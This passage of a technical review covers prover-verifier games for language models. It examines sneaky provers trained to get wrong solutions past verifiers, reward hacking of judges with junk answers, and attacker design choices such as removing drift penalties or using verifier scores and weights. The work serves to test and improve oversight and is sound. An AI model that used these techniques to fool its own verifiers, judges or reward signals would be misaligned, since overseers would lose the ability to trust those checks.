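They also ran a game without roles, in which the prover was trained only on the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until its accuracy collapsed below 20%. They then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from throughout this decline and added them to the next verifier's training data. Across verifier sizes from $10^{-4}$ to 1, the prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, with some reversals at $10^{-3}$. Verifiers between $3\times10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ improved the most. Up to $10^{-2}$, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover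 stopped collapsing within 8,000 steps.

This training worked by its own criterion, but when Kirchner and colleagues attacked the resulting verifiers with sneaky-only provers, using the other two rewards, robustness increased only sometimes. They ran these attacks at sizes $10^{-3}$ and $3\times10^{-3}$. A verifier can therefore get steadily better at resisting the kind of opponent it trained against without getting reliably better at resisting another kind. They would have missed this if they had tested the verifiers only with more score-only attackers.

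All of these experiments used one fairly easy dataset with answer keys. Some of the training problems had already appeared in the data used to prepare the prover, although a prover without that preparation behaved similarly. ChatGPT may also have attached wrong answers to some of the problems it generated, and on those problems an attacker could be rewarded for a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on the generated problems and those trained on the original ones, which suggests that these errors had little effect.

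### What the game cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the game achieved its purpose of making solutions easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's. But when a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its later solutions solved each problem several times and became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on them.

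In an earlier pilot, the contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, which fits the evidence that the flaws were becoming subtler. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The game improved legibility but produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee report the gap as 60% versus 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax* and suggest that a second model could turn an accurate but unreadable solution into a readable one.

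### Kim and Lee's decoupled game

Kim and Lee built that second model in 2026. They first train a solver for accuracy alone, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator sees both the solver's work and the true answer, so it can reuse any mistake the solver made or invent a more convincing one.

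The solver and translator are versions of Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters), and the verifier is Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion). The gap is much narrower than the OpenAI team's, although that team measured size by compute. The training follows the same pattern of rounds, and every model restarts from its base version. Solutions from the latest round always get more than half of the weight in the verifier's training mixture. The loss also differs, because this verifier estimates the probability that a single solution is correct. An experimenter could therefore set a threshold and count false acceptances directly.

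On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone, so there was almost no legibility tax. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They caution that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

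They did not attack the verifier after the game ended, either, so their evidence of robustness is still the rise in steps between the first two of the eight rounds. To save computation, they stopped each round once the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful one's. The results therefore show when the sneaky translator caught up, but not how far ahead it could have got.

Kim and Lee ended their reproduction of the original game in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to reach the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data, even though it had the right answers. This failed attack resembles a frozen-verifier test, but the doubt about shared weights applies here too. Reinforcement learning also adjusted only a very small set of added weights (a rank-1 adapter). Kim and Lee base that choice on recent results for this kind of training, but nobody has checked whether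 a rank-1 adapter is enough for an attacker.

One of their sample problems suggests what a new attacker might try. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, so the total is 168. In round 8, the sneaky translator calculates 3 times 42 and gives 126 as the answer, leaving out the final addition. The faithful translator's solution from the same round also stops at 126, but then states "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. Because the two arguments are almost identical, the verifier has to notice the missing step and do the sum itself to tell them apart. If a problem's missing step were too hard for the verifier, an attacker could skip that step and attach any answer. One example doesn't show how common this is, but sneaky-only attacks on the final verifier would test it directly.

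### Related attacks from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the sneaky-only attacks. The nearest experiment is on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to general requests and stand in for human preferences during training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, point out that the 2024 method needs an automatic way to check answers, and most such requests have none. They use a second reward model as a substitute. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the other, the attacker earns

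$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

whenever $R_1$ is above a threshold, and a lower reward otherwise. It therefore looks for answers that the target likes and the other model dislikes. A flaw that both models share would earn it little.

They compared this attacker with a score-only one on 128 prompts, using a larger reward model as the standard of truth. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above another answer and the larger model scored it below. The targeted attacker succeeded on every test prompt and the score-only attacker on 7.6%, even though the score-only attacker had trained for three times as long as it takes to produce the best chatbot. The targeted attacker could choose the most promising of four attempts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Testing with the score-only attacker alone would have made the target look fairly robust.

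The OpenAI results don't show the same ordering. There, the score-only attacker was one of the two that could still exploit the $10^{-3}$ verifier in late rounds. The difference may come from the criteria for success, or from the verifiers, since the reward model in this comparison had no adversarial training. Either way, it is hard to predict which attacker will be strongest.

Bukharin and colleagues trained their reward models on the successful attacks, which made the models harder to fool. They retrained the model from scratch after each round, much as in the prover-verifier game, and continued until the attack no longer worked, which took two rounds.

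Verifiers trained without an adversary can fail badly even under the score-only attack. *Reward Under Attack* (Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami, 2026) trained models against fixed process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The trained models earned rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of their answers were right. The problems came from AIME, a difficult competition for school students, so accuracy may already have been low before this training. The high rewards for wrong work are therefore stronger evidence of verifier failure than the low accuracy. Stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

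In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) also train a verifier against a deceptive opponent, alternating between the two every five updates so that neither faces a fixed opponent for long. But they judge the verifier by how much it helps another model solve problems, and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. They prove that an idealised version of their game converges to a Nash equilibrium, but say in a footnote that they don't claim to have found one in practice. Training a new attacker against the frozen verifier would be a better test for an equilibrium than measuring how much the verifier helps a solver, because a solver isn't trying to deceive it.

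*SPC* (2025) also trains a "sneaky generator" against a critic. To test whether an altered step is wrong, another model completes the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if completions from the original reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and completions from the altered step never do. An attacker rewarded on this basis would have to corrupt the reasoning itself, which comparing final answers can't ensure.

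Prompting a capable model to deceive takes less compute than training one to do so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tests this approach on 198 difficult science questions. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the right answer and had up to 12 rounds to defend a wrong one to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which was not warned of the deception. The smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. When the prover was also told that it faced a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few questions. The paper notes that these rates apply to two specified strategies, not to every adaptive prover. A prover trained on the verifier's verdicts could start from either strategy and keep whatever worked.

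## What a successful attack shows about the honest equilibrium

New sneaky provers beat Kirchner and colleagues' smaller verifiers, which shows that those verifiers rate some wrong solutions highly. Training may still have reached its target, because a small verifier may accept wrong solutions, and so lose to new provers, even after the best possible training.

### Worst-case loss, game value and exploitability

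Let $L(v,s)$ be the loss of verifier $v$ against sneaky prover $s$. A simple version adds two error rates: the share of the helpful prover's correct solutions that $v$ rejects, and the share of $s$'s wrong solutions that it accepts. The exploitability of $v$ is

$$E(v)=\max_s L(v,s)-\min_{v'}\max_s L(v',s).$$

The part before the minus sign is the worst-case loss, which is the verifier's loss against its strongest opponent. The part after it is the game value, the lowest worst-case loss that any verifier with the same limits could achieve.

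*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates the same kind of quantity for board and card games. Calculating it exactly would require going through every possible course of play, which is infeasible for a game like Go. Once one player's strategy is fixed, however, that player becomes part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

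A trained attacker $\hat s$ is only one of the provers in the maximum, so

$$L(v,\hat s)\le \max_s L(v,s).$$

The attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If a verifier rejects 5% of correct solutions and accepts 40% of the attacker's wrong ones, its worst-case loss is at least 0.45, but a better attacker might raise the loss to 0.9.

The attack provides no information about the game value, which depends on verifiers that nobody has trained. If a perfect verifier of this size is possible, the game value is 0 and the exploitability is at least 0.45. If no verifier of this size can get its worst-case loss below 0.45, the exploitability may be zero. Training and attacking another verifier can't show that the game value is low, because that requires an upper bound on some verifier's worst-case loss and an attack gives only a lower bound.

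The 2021 token task avoids this difficulty because its perfect rule is known in advance. The game value is 0, so every error a verifier makes under attack counts as exploitability. Nobody has a comparable rule for a small network that reads school mathematics.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs, which Kirchner and colleagues' step counts measure.

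### A solution with four steps

A small example shows the difference between loss and exploitability. Each solution has four steps, the sneaky prover puts a flaw in exactly one of them, and the verifier has time to check only one. The verifier rejects the solution if the step it checks is flawed and accepts it otherwise. It never rejects a correct solution, so its loss is the share of flawed solutions it accepts.

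Let $p_i$ be the probability that the verifier checks step $i$. A flaw in step $i$ gets through with probability $1-p_i$, so the prover's best response is to put the flaw wherever the verifier looks least. The worst-case loss is

$$\max_i\,(1-p_i)=1-\min_i p_i.$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4 and the worst-case loss is at least 75%. Checking all four steps equally often achieves exactly 75%. If the verifier also randomly rejected a share $r$ of the solutions that passed its check, its loss would rise to $r+0.75(1-r)=0.75+0.25r$, so the game value is 75%.

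The uniform verifier's exploitability is zero, and only more checking time would improve it. An attacker that gets three out of four flawed solutions past it therefore does not show that training failed.

Now suppose that the verifier checks the four steps with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It then accepts 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of flawed solutions, depending on which step contains the flaw. Against a prover that spreads its flaws evenly, the average is 75%, which equals the game value, so the loss during training looks ideal. The verifier also can't do better by changing its probabilities, because every checking rule loses 75% of the time against this prover. But a new attacker that puts every flaw in step 4 succeeds 90% of the time, so the exploitability is 15 points. A weaker attacker that settled on step 3 would succeed 80% of the time, which would show only that the exploitability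 is at least 5 points.

A verifier that always checks step 1 loses every time to an attacker that puts the flaw anywhere else. Its exploitability is 25 points, the largest possible in this game.

The example assumes that the verifier can randomise. A neural verifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its "probabilities" have to come from differences between problems that the prover can't predict. Direct search over messages would beat such a verifier every time, because the attacker could move the flaw within one problem until the solution passed. The 75% game value holds only against provers that can't work out which step the verifier will check.

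### Snapshots from a run that goes in circles

Suppose each side learns only to beat the other's latest strategy. The verifier checks step 1, so the prover moves its flaws to step 2. The verifier then learns to check step 2, so the prover moves them to step 3, and so on through step 4 and back to step 1. Every saved copy of the verifier checks a single step and loses every time to a best response. But if the verifier spends equal time on each step, its average over a full cycle is the uniform rule, which has zero exploitability.

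Accuracy during training would be a poor guide to whether training converged. Just after the verifier catches up with the prover, it detects every flaw in the game, so a copy saved then looks perfect. But an attacker trained against that copy would soon get everything past it.

The attack would correctly show the weakness of the frozen copy, which is what people normally deploy. Someone could instead deploy the average over the four phases by keeping a copy from each and choosing one at random after the prover had submitted its solution. This would let 75% of flawed solutions through, the lowest rate possible with one check. Running all four copies would catch every flaw but would take four checks per solution.

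Kirchner and colleagues' procedure works against this kind of cycling because each new verifier trains on solutions from both earlier provers and the latest one. A verifier that stopped checking step 1 would lose points on the old solutions. But the verifier could still be exploitable, because if the old flaws are spread evenly over the four steps, the 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 rule does as well on them as the uniform rule.

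Using saved copies as attackers also takes little compute. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) applies this idea to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. The method picks the most damaging opponent from copies saved during the same run instead of training a worst-case one. Copies from both before and after the moment under test generally worked better than earlier ones alone. In the four-step cycle, three of the four saved provers would beat any given saved verifier. But saved copies contain only strategies the run has already reached, so they can't replace a fresh attacker.

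### The two equilibrium theorems

Anil and colleagues prove that, under the following assumptions, a protocol for yes-or-no questions is complete and sound if and only if it reaches a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before anyone sees the question. Inputs and messages come from discrete sets, and the input determines the right answer. The prover always argues for "yes" and can choose from a set of mappings from inputs to messages. The verifier can mix deterministic rules from its own set in any proportions. The prover's mappings and the verifier's rules both include some that ignore the input. The crucial assumption is that at least one of the verifier's rules is complete and sound against the available provers.

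The argument for sufficiency is that a complete and sound rule brings the verifier's loss to zero once the prover plays its best response. If the verifier gives any weight to an incomplete or unsound rule, its loss is above zero. It could then do better by switching to a complete and sound rule, so it was not at an equilibrium.

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem covers problems with many possible answers. It makes the following assumptions:

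- Every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- A prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions.
- The verifier's loss on a solution is lowest only when its score equals the truth, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
- A solution that fits the prover's assigned role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more.

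By the theorem, a verifier $v^*$, a helpful prover $h^*$ and a sneaky prover $s^*$ form a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if $v^*$ and $h^*$ satisfy completeness and soundness.

The soundness part of the proof closely resembles an attack on a frozen verifier. At the equilibrium, the verifier's loss is zero. Suppose the verifier still gives a score above 0 to some wrong solution $z'$. Because the loss is zero, the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem must be either wrong with a score of 0 or correct, which violates its role. In both cases, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to $z'$, so it was not playing a best response, which contradicts the equilibrium. Training a new attacker is a practical way to search for a solution like $z'$.

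The proof relies on the verifier's loss being zero at equilibrium, which requires a perfect verifier to be among the options. Kirchner and colleagues treat this as established. Kim and Lee use a similar proof for their decoupled game and say that a perfect classifier would achieve zero loss. The four-step game has no perfect verifier. The best rule its verifier can commit to is the uniform one, which still accepts 75% of flawed solutions. An accepted wrong answer therefore implies either that training missed the equilibrium or that the verifier was too limited for the theorem to apply.

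When the assumptions do hold, a single wrong solution with a score above 0 refutes the exact equilibrium, as long as the problem has some chance of occurring. Refuting it hardly requires an attack, since trained networks don't output exactly 0 even for solutions they reject. Kirchner and colleagues expected their training to find only an "approximate local equilibrium".

One accepted wrong answer is little evidence about whether training reached an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a perfect verifier is possible, and the trained one errs only on one problem in a thousand, where it accepts a particular wrong answer. Its worst-case loss is 0.001, so it is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible result. To refute a claim that training came within one percentage point, an attacker would have to get wrong answers accepted on more than 1% of problems. A single striking example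 can't show that, so the false-acceptance rate on held-out problems matters more.

This reasoning depends on averaging over problems. Hammond and Adam-Day instead define the loss as the verifier's error rate on its worst problem. They prove that, for any task with a valid proof system, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of the game with this loss. If the verifier always accepts a wrong answer to even one problem, its soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is 1, which violates the requirement that $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. One repeatable exploit therefore shows that the protocol is not even an approximate equilibrium.

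A single acceptance may not be repeatable if the verifier's verdict varies from run to run. Hammond and Adam-Day allowed for this in an experiment where GPT-4o provers helped a smaller GPT-4o-mini verifier decide whether Python programs met their specifications. They ran the trained models ten times on each test problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. This worst-case count seems more relevant than the average error rate when an attacker can choose the problem, and the average seems more relevant when problems come from ordinary use.

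### Five explanations of a success

An attack can succeed because the correctness labels are wrong, the attacker falls outside the class the verifier was meant to resist, the verifier is too limited to be sound, training was unfinished, or training settled on a poor local solution. These causes need different remedies, and it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to rule out.

#### Wrong correctness labels

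Suppose, for illustration, that the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 test problems. A score-only attacker that solves every problem correctly will be marked wrong on those 20. A perfect verifier accepts all 20 answers, so its measured false-acceptance rate is 100%. If a sneaky attacker instead gives 950 answers that the key marks wrong, the same errors could add only about two percentage points to the measured rate.

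To check whether the answer key is wrong, someone can solve a sample of the problems on which the verifier accepted an answer marked as incorrect. If most of those answers turn out to be right, the attack has found errors in the key.

Timbers and colleagues' attack on a Go program shows that the scoring rule can determine whether an attack counts as a success. They trained the program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and it beat two older Go programs every time. Their attacker learned to play on until the board was almost full and both sides passed, and the software then scored the game as a win for the attacker. Human players would have removed the dead stones first and given the game to the program. By the software's own rule, the exploit was real, because the program confidently predicted a win in positions that the rule scored as losses.

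#### An attacker outside the agreed class

A successful attack does not contradict a claim of soundness against the original class of provers if the attacker is outside that class. An attacker on Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, for example, might be a larger model than the original provers, or might train without the penalty those provers had for drifting from the initial model. In the token task, an attacker that could send token 1 when the bit is 0 would beat every complete verifier, because no token would then prove anything.

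The experimenter can repeat the attack with the original starting model, information and penalty. If this matched attacker fails where the unrestricted one succeeded, the verifier may still be sound against the agreed class, though the matched attacker may also just have needed more training. Under Kim and Lee's stricter definition, the class includes every attacker. The experimenter can also score the winning solutions with the original game's reward, including any penalty. If they would have earned the old sneaky prover more than its own solutions did, that prover was not playing a best response.

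#### A verifier too limited to be sound

If a verifier is too small to check the mathematics at all, a successful attack reflects a high game value, and the verifier's exploitability may be low or zero.

An experimenter can train a new verifier of the same size on a large labelled set of the attacker's wrong solutions and correct ones. If it can't tell them apart on new problems, even though the attacker is no longer changing, further rounds of the game are unlikely to help. If a larger verifier succeeds with the same data, that suggests the smaller one failed because of its size, not the training method. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this pattern in a version of their graph-comparison task where the verifier could ask questions. Larger verifiers learned to solve the task and smaller ones did not.

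If the new verifier learns to catch the exploit, the original failure could still reflect a basic limit. In the four-step game, a verifier trained on flaws in step 4 would always check step 4 and catch every flaw there, but the game value would still be 75%. Ruling out a basic limit would require testing the retrained verifier against a new attacker.

A verifier near the limit of its ability may also do badly when nobody is attacking it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as provers and verifiers without training them further. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts fell close to chance, with the answers it accepted about as accurate as those it rejected. The paper attributes this to a lack of subject knowledge. If a verifier judges ordinary solutions well and fails only under attack, it has at least part of the ability it needs, so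 insufficient training becomes a more plausible explanation for the failure.

#### Unfinished training or a poor local solution

At a local equilibrium, neither side can gain by switching to a nearby strategy, but a much better one may exist farther away. Gradient training can stop at a local equilibrium because it changes a network in small steps.

The experimenter can train the old sneaky prover further against the frozen verifier and compare it with a fresh attacker. If the old prover makes no progress while the fresh attacker succeeds, the original game probably settled on a poor local solution. If the old prover also improves quickly, the pair had not reached even a local equilibrium, and training was either unfinished or cycling.

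Evaluators can also resume the original game for both sides and attack later checkpoints with the same budget. If training was unfinished, the attacks should become less successful. If it was cycling, their success should rise and fall, and old exploits should start working again. If it was stuck at a poor local solution, their success should stay about the same, although a training run with a different seed or reward might find a better solution.

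These patterns can take a long time to emerge. In Kirchner and colleagues' game with the correctness-gated reward, an observer who stopped at round 3 could have concluded that training was stuck in a poor local solution, but step counts rose from round 5, which fits slow training better.

Of the five explanations, only a limited verifier would imply that the game has no honest equilibrium for this verifier to reach. Under the other four, there may be an honest equilibrium that better training would find.

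### When no new prover gains and the verifier is useless

A pair of networks can also pass the test without having learned a complete and sound protocol. Anil and colleagues proved that every such protocol is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time. But not every equilibrium of that game is a complete and sound protocol, because the verifier may ignore the prover.

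The bare-number game had an equilibrium of this kind, and so does the token task. Suppose the prover always sends token 7 and the verifier accepts half of all claims at random, whatever the token. Neither can gain by changing alone. A new attacker would get half of its false claims accepted, as the old prover did, however long it trained. An experimenter who looked only for an improvement over the old prover would conclude that training had converged. That would be true in the narrow sense that the prover and verifier had reached a Nash equilibrium, but the protocol would be no more accurate than a coin toss.

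The false-acceptance rate of 50% would show that this verifier is flawed. But if only one claim in ten is true and the messages contain no information, a verifier that minimises mistakes will reject every claim, so no attack can reveal the flaw.

Training can move towards this kind of outcome. Anil and colleagues studied a version of the token task in which the prover commits first and knows that the verifier will adapt. If the prover revealed the bit, the verifier would reject every false claim with certainty, and the prover's logarithmic loss would be infinite. If the prover sends the same token for both bits, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, which limits the prover's loss to $\log 2\approx0.69$. The prover therefore achieves a lower loss by sending uninformative messages.

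They took precautions against this in their own training, where neither side formally moved first. They updated the verifier several times for each prover update, which helped stop the verifier from ignoring the messages early on. They also trained the prover to solve the task before the game began, so that its first messages were likely to relate to the right answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day had a milder problem with their code verifiers. They fine-tuned the models only on runs in which the verifier's guess was right. The verifier accepted few programs at the start, both in debate and when it worked alone, and this training made it accept even fewer. They corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true labels, and they replaced fewer as training went on. The uncorrected verifiers could easily have looked robust to an attack because they accepted so few programs.

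### Training a new verifier as well

A full test also freezes the provers and trains a new verifier against them. One benefit is that the experimenter no longer needs to know the game value. If the helpful prover stays fixed, whatever the sneaky prover gains is the verifier's loss. Writing $V$ for the game value, the duality gap of a frozen pair is

$$\max_{s'}L(v,s')-\min_{v'}L(v',s)=\Big[\max_{s'}L(v,s')-V\Big]+\Big[V-\min_{v'}L(v',s)\Big].$$

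The left bracket is the verifier's exploitability and the right bracket is the sneaky prover's. Neither can be negative, and $V$ cancels when the brackets are added. Timbers and colleagues use the same cancellation to measure how far a pair of game-playing programs is from equilibrium.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that calculating the gap exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so in practice trained opponents replace optimal ones. The loss against a trained attacker $\hat s$ is at most the loss against the strongest possible attacker, and a trained verifier $\hat v$ has at least as high a loss as the best possible verifier, so the difference $L(v,\hat s)-L(\hat v,s)$ is a lower bound on the gap. A large difference proves that the pair is far from equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the new networks trained badly.

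The table shows results for several frozen pairs in the four-step game, assuming both new opponents play perfect best responses. Each percentage is the share of flawed solutions that get through.

| Frozen verifier and sneaky prover | Original pair | With a new prover | With a new verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all steps equally; spreads flaws evenly | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
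| Checks with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1; spreads flaws evenly | 75% | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Always checks step 1; always puts the flaw in step 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Always checks step 1; always puts the flaw in step 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The uniform pair has a high loss that neither a new prover nor a new verifier can change, as expected of a verifier that has reached its limit. In the last row, a new prover gains nothing because the old one already succeeds every time, but a new verifier does much better by learning to check step 2. An experimenter who trained only a new prover could wrongly conclude that the old verifier had reached its limit.

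Training a new verifier can also show that the old one ignores useful information in the solutions. Suppose the helpful prover writes out its working, the sneaky prover's working contains visible errors, and the old verifier scores every solution at one half. No new prover can gain against the old verifier, because its score never changes. But a new verifier trained on the same solutions could learn to spot the errors, which would show that the old one was not playing a best response.

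A new verifier trained against the frozen provers can't expose the bare-number equilibrium, because their solutions give it nothing to learn from. Whatever share $q$ of solutions it accepts, its loss is $(1-q)+q=1$. With this helpful prover held fixed, the game value is also 1, so the useless verifier has zero exploitability.

To find a better protocol, the experimenter has to change both the prover and the verifier, for example by training the helpful prover against a new verifier that accepts only answers that show their working. If the loss falls well below 1, the old pair was stuck at a poor Nash equilibrium. Changing both is closer to the verifier-leading game in the theorems.

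Hammond and Adam-Day used two comparisons that take less compute than training new provers. In the graph task, they replaced the trained prover with one that sent random messages. A verifier that ignores the prover would do equally well with either, but their verifiers did better with the trained prover. The difference was largest for verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to solve it with help. In the code task, they compared each protocol with a verifier trained without a prover. Every protocol was more accurate than that verifier, by around 11% for the two best.

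## How the attacker's strength limits what a failed attack shows

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the verifier's worst-case loss. When the attack fails, the value of that result depends on how likely the attacker was to find a flaw if there was one. Let $f$ be the chance, before the test, that the verifier has a serious flaw, and let $d$ be the chance that the attack finds such a flaw if it exists. After a failed attack, the chance of a flaw is

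$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}.$$

If the verifier has a 50% chance of having a flaw before the attack ($f$), and the attack has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that exists ($d$), a failed attack lowers the chance of a flaw to 9%. If $d is only 20%, the chance is still 44%. Nobody can calculate $d$ for a neural verifier, but several choices in the attacker's design raise or lower it.

### Exploits the starting model never tries

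In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which of a judge's flaws an attacker would exploit first. They based the prediction on the fact that reinforcement learning can't reinforce what a model never tries. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge, another language model, compared each answer with a reference answer. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

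Before each run, they took 14 known types of junk answer and measured how often the starting model wrote each type ($p$) and how often the judge accepted it ($a$). Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded junk answers of one type per step was

$$\text{exposure}=256\,p\,a.$$

Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 types of junk, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by junk, before most of the runs. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right type in six runs, and the model's propensity alone in two.

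An attack can fail even when the judge is badly flawed. In one comparison, the judge accepted one type of junk on 90% of problems. Attackers that had seen junk in fine-tuning exploited this judge in all three matched runs, while attackers that had not seen any failed to in all three of theirs, even after 300 training steps. The failed runs alone would have given no sign of the flaw.

A successful attack can understate how bad the verifier is, because the attacker doesn't always find the most damaging flaw first. In one setting, the starting model wrote one type of junk in 2.1% of responses and the verifier accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. It wrote another type in only 0.6% of responses, and the verifier accepted that type 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The attacker found the more common type first in both runs. In one run it later switched to the rarer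 type, but in the other the rarer type had disappeared from its outputs by then, so it never learned the more reliable exploit.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the model they were training was too weak to find the flaws in a small off-the-shelf verifier. Results from Lyu and colleagues, who attacked the same verifier with models that had been exposed to junk, support this suspicion. One of their three runs succeeded against the original verifier, and all three succeeded against the version that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for accuracy.

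The study was limited to one small attacker, 14 types of exploit that were already public, and judges that only had to compare answers. Exploits also don't normally arise from fine-tuning on junk. And the judge's acceptance rate is already a good predictor of whether an attacker will exploit a given type at all. On the main set of judges, it ranked an exploited type above an unexploited one 94% of the time, against 97% for exposure. Still, measuring $p$ takes only a few thousand samples from the attacker before training, and it shows which known flaws the attack has little chance of finding.

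In a prover-verifier game, researchers can fine-tune a new attacker on the old sneaky prover's solutions. But the verifier has already trained on many of them, so an attacker that imitates them may start with exploits that no longer work. A new attacker that starts from the same model as the original prover also probably shares its blind spots. If neither ever tries a certain kind of error, the game won't have trained the verifier to catch it, and the test won't reveal the problem. A second attacker from a different model family would tend to try different errors.

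### The reward and the problems

A verifier can resist an attacker trained on one of Kirchner and colleagues' three rewards and be fooled by an attacker trained on another. An attacker rewarded only for the verifier's score may, if it can solve most of the problems, get better at solving them rather than learning to fool the verifier.

Lyu and colleagues saw something like this when they varied the difficulty of the problems. They had 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs, the attacker exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. GRPO offers an explanation. It measures each reward against the average of its group, in units of the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with a share $q$ of accepted responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

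$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gave an accepted response an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted junk response therefore changed the attacker much more on hard problems, where few other responses earned a reward. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which could explain some of the difference.

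An attacker that is penalised for right answers should be less sensitive to problem difficulty, because it can no longer earn reward by solving the problem correctly. But if it isn't told the true answer to a yes-or-no question that it can't solve, it will argue for the correct side about half of the time, and it will then be penalised for an argument that may have been highly persuasive. It also can't take a correct derivation and change one step, which is often the hardest kind of error to spot. Such an attack may therefore fail because the attacker is bad at mathematics, and the failure will be mistaken for evidence that the verifier is robust.

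### The penalty for drifting

Experimenters often penalise an attacker for moving away from its starting model, to keep its text readable. Suppose the attacker maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. If $\pi_0(z)$ is the starting model's probability of writing solution $z$, and $R(z)$ is the reward for it, the best possible attacker writes $z$ with probability

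$$\pi^*(z)\propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}.$$

The starting model might write a particular exploit one time in a million. If the verifier always accepts that exploit, for a reward of 1, and rejects everything else, for a reward of 0, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, and the trained attacker uses the exploit about 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, and the attacker uses it 99.8% of the time. These percentages are also the verifier's measured false-acceptance rates, even though the verifier is the same in both cases. More training wouldn't change either rate, because both attackers have already reached their optimum.

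Lyu and colleagues trained without such a penalty, while Kirchner and colleagues used a small one. A penalty makes sense if the claim is only about provers that write ordinary text. Otherwise, the attack is worth repeating with the penalty reduced or removed, since a large change in the result would show that the penalty had been protecting the verifier.

### Access to the verifier, and search

An attacker trained only on whether the verifier accepts its solutions gets little training signal at first. If the verifier rejects all eight solutions in a GRPO group, they all earn the same reward and the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. An attacker that receives the verifier's numerical score instead can learn from differences between rejected solutions and gradually improve until one is accepted.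 Rounding the scores can remove this advantage, since a verifier that reports 0.00 for every wrong solution gives the attacker no more information than a rejection.

Access to the verifier's weights also helps the attacker, who can use them to calculate which parts of a solution are lowering its score. An attack without this access can still show that a verifier is flawed, but its failure is weak evidence that the verifier would withstand an opponent with the weights. This limitation matters most for verifiers whose weights are public.

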